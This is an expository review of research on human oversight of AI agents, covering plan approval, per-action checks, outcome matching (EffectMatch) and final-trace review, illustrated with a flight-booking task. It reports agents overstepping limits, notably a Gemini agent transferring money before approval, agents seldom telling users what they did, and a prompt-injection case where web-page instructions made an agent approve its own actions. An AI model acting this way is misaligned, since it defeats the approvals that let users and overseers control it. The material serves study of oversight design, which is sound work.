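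Their experiments suggest that newer models are much better at stopping when something prompts them to. In one set of tasks, a user asked an agent to cancel "the" reservation under a certain name, or made a similar request, and the search reported two matching records but displayed only one. Thirty-six earlier models went ahead in 54% of runs, compared with 20% when the search displayed both records. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra always opened the second record and never went ahead. But when nothing in the search indicated a second record, these three went ahead in 93% to 100% of runs. A fare search that returned prices without baggage terms would leave even a careful agent equally uninformed.

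Telling the user afterwards was less reliable. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier models a way to undo their actions. Twelve of them acted despite the count, and 11 of those 12 told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

A planner could have foreseen the baggage question and asked it before the search. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a review, held when an agent is about to execute a plan, that turns any unresolved choice with serious consequences into a question for the user before the dependent work begins. The hotel's fee is harder to ask about in advance, because the agent learns of it only by reading the booking. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that some information becomes available only after a tool call succeeds, and that permission prompts can appear after the agent has formed its plan.

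### When the agent goes past the approval

An agent may recognise that it needs a new approval and still not wait for it. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, includes a task in which the agent must get a manager's approval before transferring money. In one run with a Gemini model, the manager approved $43,650. The agent then found evidence for a payment of $51,800, requested approval for that amount, saw that the request was still pending, and transferred the money anyway. The manager approved the request about three minutes later. The run earned no credit, because the later approval couldn't authorise a transfer that had already happened. The equivalent on the flight task would be asking the traveller about the $430 seat and buying it before they reply.

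Approving a plan can also give the agent more freedom than the plan requires. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), accepting a plan in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, switches the session to a new permission mode. Depending on the option the user chooses, the agent may then edit files without asking, or work in an "auto mode" in which a classifier helps manage permissions. The handbook warns that approving a plan is not blanket permission for any method. But the user approves the plan and sets how often the agent should ask for permission with the same click.

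### Magentic-UI: approving plans and actions

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), places checkpoints at the plan and again at individual actions. Its central agent, the Orchestrator, plans the task and assigns the steps to other agents, such as one that operates a web browser and one that writes code.

Work starts with co-planning, in which the Orchestrator asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes a plan as a list of steps in plain language. It can search the web while planning, so it may already know some fares. The user can edit the steps, ask for a new version or accept the plan, and the agents do nothing until the user accepts. The researchers chose plain language because a plan written as a program would be harder for users to read, though more flexible.

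After each round of execution, the Orchestrator checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works. If it decides the plan needs to change, it returns to planning and asks the user to approve the new version, so the user can refuse changes at this level. The user can also pause the agents, take control of the browser and hand it back.

A separate component, ActionGuard, checks every action before it runs. Developers label each type of action by whether it can be undone. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user has to approve it. Scrolling is never irreversible, so it goes ahead without approval. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a language model reads the proposed click and decides whether to ask the user. This partly solves the problem with Plan-and-Act, where the button that buys a ticket looks like any other, but the checkpoint then depends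 on the model's judgement.

Twelve people tried the system in hour-long sessions, overseeing three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing aquarium prices. Many edited the plan, usually to add their own preferences. Four participants said the agents followed plans faithfully, while three were disappointed that the system hadn't adopted their changes.

They agreed more about approvals. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, but participants who mentioned payments, emails and subscriptions wanted to approve those. Three found it excessive when the system asked them to approve a plan change they had just requested. Four wanted a third option besides approving or rejecting an action. The traveller would want one too if the agent asked to buy the $380 seat, because neither approving nor rejecting would tell the agent to add a bag. Five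 participants wanted the agent to ask more clarifying questions, so people who disliked needless approvals didn't necessarily want fewer interruptions.

The favourable comments on fidelity are weak evidence that the agents kept to their plans. Mozannar and colleagues report that an agent can re-plan within a step without going back to the Orchestrator, and that agents often did more than the step described. Users could easily miss these departures because the interface hides individual actions once a step is complete. Plans were also short, with a median of two steps on three of the four benchmarks. A two-step plan for the flight task might be "find and buy a flight for at most $400" and "cancel the hotel night", which would leave almost every choice to be made within a step.

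It is also unclear how much plan approval improves results. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, a simulated user with extra information about each task raised accuracy from 30.3% to 51.9%. But this user also helped agents that got stuck and supplied an answer when they had none.

Magentic-UI's action checks did help security. None of 24 staged attacks worked against the default system. With its protections switched off, hidden instructions on web pages could make an agent log in to Magentic-UI's own interface and approve its own actions, which would defeat the purpose of requiring approval.

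### EffectMatch: approving an outcome

A person can approve an action and still get a result that nobody approved. For instance, an airline's website might add travel insurance during the purchase. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces EffectMatch, which compares the lasting changes an action makes with the changes someone approved.

For the flight task, the approved outcome might be:

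```
ticket:       none   -> Wednesday 7 a.m., no checked bag, $380
hotel night:  booked -> cancelled, $60 fee, $90 refund
all other bookings and charges: unchanged
```

The system works in four steps:

1. The user or the application approves the list of changes, $A$. EffectMatch ties this approval to its source, the current state of the task, the current version of the plan and a single execution.
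2. Before the action runs, EffectMatch checks that the approval is still valid and marks it as used.
3. Where possible, it runs the action in a private copy or a database transaction that it can still cancel, and records all the changes, $E$.
4. It saves the result only if its record of the changes is complete and $E = A$. Otherwise it discards the changes and blocks any later step that depends on them.

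If the fare rises to $395, the old approval no longer applies, even though the price is within the traveller's limit. If the connection fails during the purchase, the agent can't use the same approval to try again, because it might buy a second ticket.

The last two steps work best with a database that the developer controls. An airline won't usually let an outside program inspect a purchase before it takes effect. With such services, EffectMatch can restrict the request, read back the booking afterwards and stop the hotel cancellation if something is wrong, but it can't undo the ticket purchase.

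Zhang and colleagues planted faults in database tasks and in simulated shopping, customer support and travel tasks. The faults included missing, repeated and altered changes. They ran each test three times.

| Tasks | Correct results saved with EffectMatch | Wrong results saved by direct execution | Wrong results saved with EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 database tasks | 9 of 9 | 27 | 0 |
| 12 business tasks | 36 of 36 | 117 | 0 |
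| 206 business tasks | 618 of 618 | 492 | 0 |

A simpler safeguard, which discarded the work whenever a tool reported an error, let through all 117 wrong results in the 12-task test. In the larger test, it also rejected 21 correct results from runs that had recovered from a tool error.

The perfect scores follow largely from the design, since a result counts as "wrong" if it differs from the approved outcome, and EffectMatch rejects exactly those results if it records every change. The tests of its other checks are more informative. When the researchers removed the link between an approval and a particular execution, the system accepted all 45 attempts to use an approval for the wrong execution, although the resulting data was correct. In 54 runs with live agents, every agent produced the right result, so those runs show that EffectMatch can work with real agents but not that it catches their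 mistakes. Three of the results were not saved at first because the agent never called the tool that finishes the task.

EffectMatch typically added only about a millisecond in the business tasks, not counting the time the language model takes. Most of the effort goes into writing down the outcomes. Zhang and colleagues wrote them by hand for the 12 business tasks and three database tasks, and left the other 18 database tasks for later work. For the 206 tasks, they used the saved results of earlier clean runs as the approved outcomes. This tests how well EffectMatch enforces approved outcomes, but a traveller booking a new trip would have no earlier run to take them from.

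One customer asked to cancel whatever part of an order could still be cancelled. To approve the outcome, someone had to establish that the phone had arrived and the case hadn't shipped, then work out a refund of 35 and how to split it between two payment methods. In a database task, the detailed instructions implied nine employees but the last sentence stated ten, so the researchers had to pick one. Writing an outcome exposes this kind of ambiguity but doesn't resolve it. The researchers left requests with unresolved choices out of the 12-task set. The flight request also has an unresolved choice, about the bag.

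### What would make plan approval meaningful

Making the plan binding would hold the executor to the choices the traveller settled, but it wouldn't make the traveller better informed when approving them. The executor couldn't buy the $430 seat or cancel the room first. It would also have to buy the $380 seat without a bag, even if the traveller hadn't realized that the fare excluded one.

Asking for approval again after a material change deals with what the traveller never considered, if someone can define "material". As *Matoi* (2026) explains, cancelling an approval after any change repeats work when the change is unrelated, but reusing an old approval can let in new consequences. For the flight task, a reasonable rule would require new approval for changes to the total cost, what the ticket includes, the arrival time or anything the traveller can't get back. The hotel's fee would then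 need new approval, but a different seat number wouldn't. Each new tool call wouldn't need it either, because, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out, several calls may carry out one decision that the user has already approved.

The new approval also has to be explicit. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a system in which answering a question doesn't authorise the action it was about. If the traveller says they have a suitcase, the agent still needs permission to spend $430. A separate program writes the confirmation from the current data, and each confirmation covers only one action, as long as that action doesn't change.

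Approving an outcome is the most precise option, but it is possible only once the agent knows the fares and the hotel's terms, which is a strong reason to move the approval later. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests letting an agent explore with limited access first, then ask separately for any further authority. The traveller's request could authorise the agent to read and search, but give it no purchase tool. The planner would then present both fares, the bag and the hotel's fee, and the traveller would approve one exact outcome for a program to enforce. This needs no more approvals than the original plan did, and the traveller would know what they were agreeing to.

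A plan written after the search lacks strict control-flow integrity, so a misleading web page could influence which options the traveller sees, though not what the executor does after the approval. Some charges also appear only on the last page of a purchase, so the executor would still need a way to stop and come back to the traveller with a new price.

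## What people catch at plan, action and final review

Showing the traveller an exact outcome helps only if the traveller notices any errors in it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* sorts the work of developers who supervise agents into four kinds: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. Researchers have run experiments on all four, mostly in 2026.

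### Editing the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) was the largest of these experiments, with 248 people recruited online. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo carried out six everyday tasks with simulated tools. About half of the participants could edit the agent's plan before it ran, and the others had to accept it. Separately, about half could correct each action as it came up, which made four groups of roughly 60 people.

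Three of the starting plans were sound and three had flaws. The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5. The table shows these scores and the percentage of correct results in each group. It gives scores after editing as a range because two groups edited plans.

| Task | Plan score before editing | After editing | Correct: no involvement | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
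| Two currency trades | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
| TV repair booking | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44 | 36 | 42 | 52 |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| Return flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6 | 3 | 23 | 22 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54 | 47 | 53 | 56 |

On average, neither kind of involvement made a statistically significant difference to the results. But in two tasks, the results depended heavily on where the person stepped in.

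In the currency task, the plan put both trades into one step. The agent turned each main step into a single action, so it left out one trade. Someone editing the plan could split the step in two. People who could only correct actions couldn't add the missing trade, and none of them got the right result. In the Japan task, the plan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only people who checked the actions could fix that.

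A plan check and an action check therefore catch different mistakes, and neither can replace the other. But most people missed the mistake even when they were checking at the stage where they could correct it. Only about one in eight fixed the currency task, and fewer than one in four fixed the trip task.

All three plans that were sound to begin with got worse when people edited them. For the alarms, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75% among people who edited the plan and then let the agent run. He et al. don't isolate the reason. Participants used the delete button more often than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined (394 times versus 309), and one complained that the plans were far too detailed. Some participants may have deleted details the agent needed.

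The researchers also asked participants whether they trusted each plan. They counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a plan with a perfect score or distrusted one with a lower score. On the three tasks with flawed plans, only 3% to 27% of each group had calibrated trust, because most people trusted the plan. Being able to edit the plan made no reliable difference. One participant wrote that they had mostly left the default plans alone because "they looked fine".

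People who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and they were less confident in the plans.

Even a perfect plan led to a correct result only about two-thirds of the time. Nearly half of the failures occurred because GPT-3.5-turbo couldn't produce a valid action. Current models would rarely fail this way, so the success rates are out of date. The finding about trust will likely hold for longer, since a better model's flawed plans will probably look at least as convincing.

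### Overseeing an agent on live websites

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 participants and live websites. The strategies differed in how people divided the work with the agent and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but people using these strategies were not correspondingly better at intervening once such an action was visible.

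This seems to conflict with the previous experiment, in which involvement in planning had little overall benefit. But every agent in that experiment followed a plan, and the researchers varied only whether people could edit it. Chen and colleagues compared whole strategies, some based on plans and some not. Having the agent work from a plan could prevent problems even if people add little by editing it.

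There are several possible reasons why plans helped less with intervention. A plan covers only what someone foresaw, so reading it may not warn the supervisor about the remaining problems. A person who has approved "buy the best flight" may also see the purchase as the expected next step and not check for a missing bag. And if problems are rarer, researchers have fewer chances to observe an intervention, so any difference in success is harder to detect.

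Chen and colleagues' interviews fit the first two explanations. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to need their judgement, not only on which controls they had.

Supervising an agent may also narrow a person's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people used websites with manipulative designs, doing eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but added mental load and made them focus on some parts of the screen and neglect others.

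### When to interrupt a task

Checking every step takes time, but checking only at the end can mean redoing most of the work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) model this trade-off in *When Should Users Check?* They first watched eight people use commercial agents, and seven disliked checking only at the end. When the final result looked wrong, participants usually went through the history from the beginning, found the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

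The model assigns a time to each part of this routine. Let $c$ be the time for a check, $d$ the time to inspect one past step, and $r$ the time for the agent to redo one. Let $V(i)$ be the expected time still needed for checks and repairs once the user has verified everything up to step $i$. If the next check comes after step $j$, this time is

$$T(i,j) = c + \Pr(\text{no error})\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} \Pr(\text{first error at } m)\,\big[(m-i)\,d + (j-m+1)\,r + V(m-1)\big].$$

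The bracket covers the case where the first error is at step $m$. The user inspects the steps up to $m$, the agent redoes everything from $m$ to $j$, and the process continues from the last good step. The best schedule uses the $j$ that minimizes $T(i,j)$. Zhou and colleagues leave out the time to explain a correction because it doesn't affect where the checks should go.

Suppose the traveller's agent collects the fares and hotel terms, then writes a comparison, before it proposes a flight. Each of these two steps takes 60 seconds and is right 80% of the time. A check takes 10 seconds, and inspecting a past step takes 5.

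- **A check after each step.** For one step, $V = 10 + 0.2\,(5 + 60 + V)$, which gives 28.75 seconds. Two steps take 57.5 seconds.
- **One check at the end.** An error in the first step means redoing both. An error in only the second, which has a probability of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, means inspecting two steps and redoing one. So $V = 10 + 0.2\,(5 + 120 + V) + 0.16\,(10 + 60 + 28.75)$, which gives 63.5 seconds.

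The extra check saves 6 seconds. But if each step is right 95% of the time, it adds 6.6 seconds, raising the total from 21.3 seconds with one check to 27.9 with two.

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the scheduled checks, and seven preferred checking at the end.

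The time saved depended heavily on where the agent made its mistake. The extra checks saved about 29% for early mistakes and 2% for those in the middle, but added 4.5% for late ones. Every pair of runs in the comparison contained a mistake. Extra checks can only add time to a run without one, so the average saving in ordinary use would be smaller.

The model also assumes that people always notice a mistake when they check. In the preliminary study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 runs, and the other experiments suggest that people often miss much more than that.

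The best places to check an agent's work are where the agent is unreliable, and these have no special connection to the handoff from planner to executor. In a simulation of a 16-step task with an error-prone stretch from step 6 to step 9, the checks clustered in that stretch. The model assumes a fixed list of steps and a correct starting point, so it doesn't include checking the plan as an option. Zhou and colleagues still recommend reviewing the plan first, because early mistakes often come from a misunderstood goal.

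If redoing a step is very expensive, as with a non-refundable ticket, the quickest schedule would put a check just before it. But the version of the model Zhou and colleagues tested counts only time and assumes the agent can redo any step. When they raised the reliability of each step to 99% in the 16-step task, the model's schedule had a single check at the end. On the flight task, that check would come after the purchase. They suggest also counting money and risk, and requiring some checks before high-stakes actions.

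### Approving one action at a time

A confirmation just before the purchase comes at the right time, but the traveller may still miss a problem, such as a harmless-looking $50 bag that takes the total past the $400 limit.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much information people need to catch agent requests that break a user's instructions. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the instructions.

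| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

On the flight task, the last version would state that buying the bag brings the total to $430 and show the traveller's original limit beside that figure. It wouldn't label the purchase a violation, so the traveller would still have to judge whether it was one.

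Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjustment for differences between tasks, the last version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each version.

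A program may handle clear violations better than a person. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where an agent's data comes from and blocks actions that break the user's rules or that it can't assess. In a separate test with two small open models, it cut runs with unsafe effects from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, out of 120 each. It also stopped each model from finishing four harmless runs. The researchers suggest that people could decide cases where the monitor lacks evidence.

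Another way to reduce the burden on people is to let them set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another had a model review the actions, and a third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

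The group with rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the model's reviews did (3.2 to 25.8). The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

People mostly used the rules to postpone the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. With four rules each, the group must have had 35 members. They faced 245 overreaching actions, of which 148 (about 60%) went ahead. People approved 133 of those when asked, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

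People approved more overreach when they had fewer prompts, but the three designs differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. People may also have wanted some of the overreach they approved. For example, a traveller may be glad to have a seat upgrade that an agent booked without being asked. Still, the result counts against the idea that fewer prompts automatically lead to more careful decisions.

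### Reviewing a finished run

A final review comes too late to stop a purchase, but it could still catch a wrong date in time to change the ticket. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of how well people find such errors in a trace, the record of an agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

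In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI for the same pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks as in the interviews about its approvals. Ten of the 12 completed attempts to compare aquarium prices ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and guessed it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart emphasised the agent's steps, a text summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants correctly judged it 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. Each design came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

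People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". This is a problem for plan approval too, because a plan shows only the process. It may also help explain why so many people trusted the flawed plans in the experiment with 248 participants.

In the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace and compared this display with a copy of Magentic-UI's normal one. Each participant judged four answers with each display, half of them wrong.

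| | Normal display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small rise in accuracy with the new display comes entirely from two correct answers that people wrongly rejected with the normal one. The new display helped people find errors faster, but it also made them more confident when they missed one. With so few participants, the size of that effect is very uncertain (Hedges' g of 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 1.88).

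The display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had met according to its own trace, even if the trace was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have reassured people. A summary based on the agent's own account can repeat the agent's mistakes, as can a verifier that runs on the same model as the executor.

Programmers had similar trouble in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which planted silent defects in tasks that people completed with a coding agent. In 65 of 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the mandatory one before merging the code, but they recognised the defect in only 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed 25% of the defects in the first round and improved in the second, but still fixed only 49%.

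### How the experiments compare

Across the experiments, people at checkpoints did not reliably catch problems. Many participants approved unsafe actions or accepted wrong answers even when they had the information to judge them. People can also like a safeguard that does not protect them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants felt more confident without catching more errors, and the 81% figure from Zhou and colleagues measures preference for a schedule, not the ability to spot mistakes.

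The best checkpoint is harder to identify, because none of these experiments showed people the same mistake in the plan, at the action and in the final result. He et al. came closest, but the currency error in their study was visible in the plan and the itinerary error arose only later.

Problems were also much more common in the laboratory than a traveller would expect from a product on sale.

| Study | What people supervised | Share with a problem |
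|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo with simulated tools | 3 of 6 starting plans |
| Zhou and colleagues | Simulated agent with planned mistakes | 6 of 7 runs |
| Hossain and colleagues | Fixed set of scenarios | 6 of 12 requests |
| Yan | Scripted day | 7 of 18 actions |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Recorded runs with GPT-5 | 4 of 8 answers |

Suppose that 1 in 100 requests is unsafe and people decide as accurately as they did with Hossain and colleagues' best screen. Out of 10,000 requests, they would refuse about 76 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 1,400 harmless ones, so roughly 95% of their refusals would be mistakes. They would probably start approving requests more readily and then miss more unsafe ones.

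Real supervisors also have other work to do, whereas participants in a study know that their job is to look for mistakes. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners told interviewers that how closely they watch agents depends on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time available. Several often skipped the agent's reasoning because there was too much of it.

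On the other hand, people may be more careful with their own money. A participant who approves a simulated payment loses nothing, while a traveller buying a real ticket has a reason to read the baggage terms. The traveller also knows about the suitcase and the noon meeting, which a participant acting for a fictional user would know only if the instructions mentioned them. Simulated tasks may therefore underestimate how well people catch mistakes that depend on their own plans, even if they overestimate how long people will keep checking.
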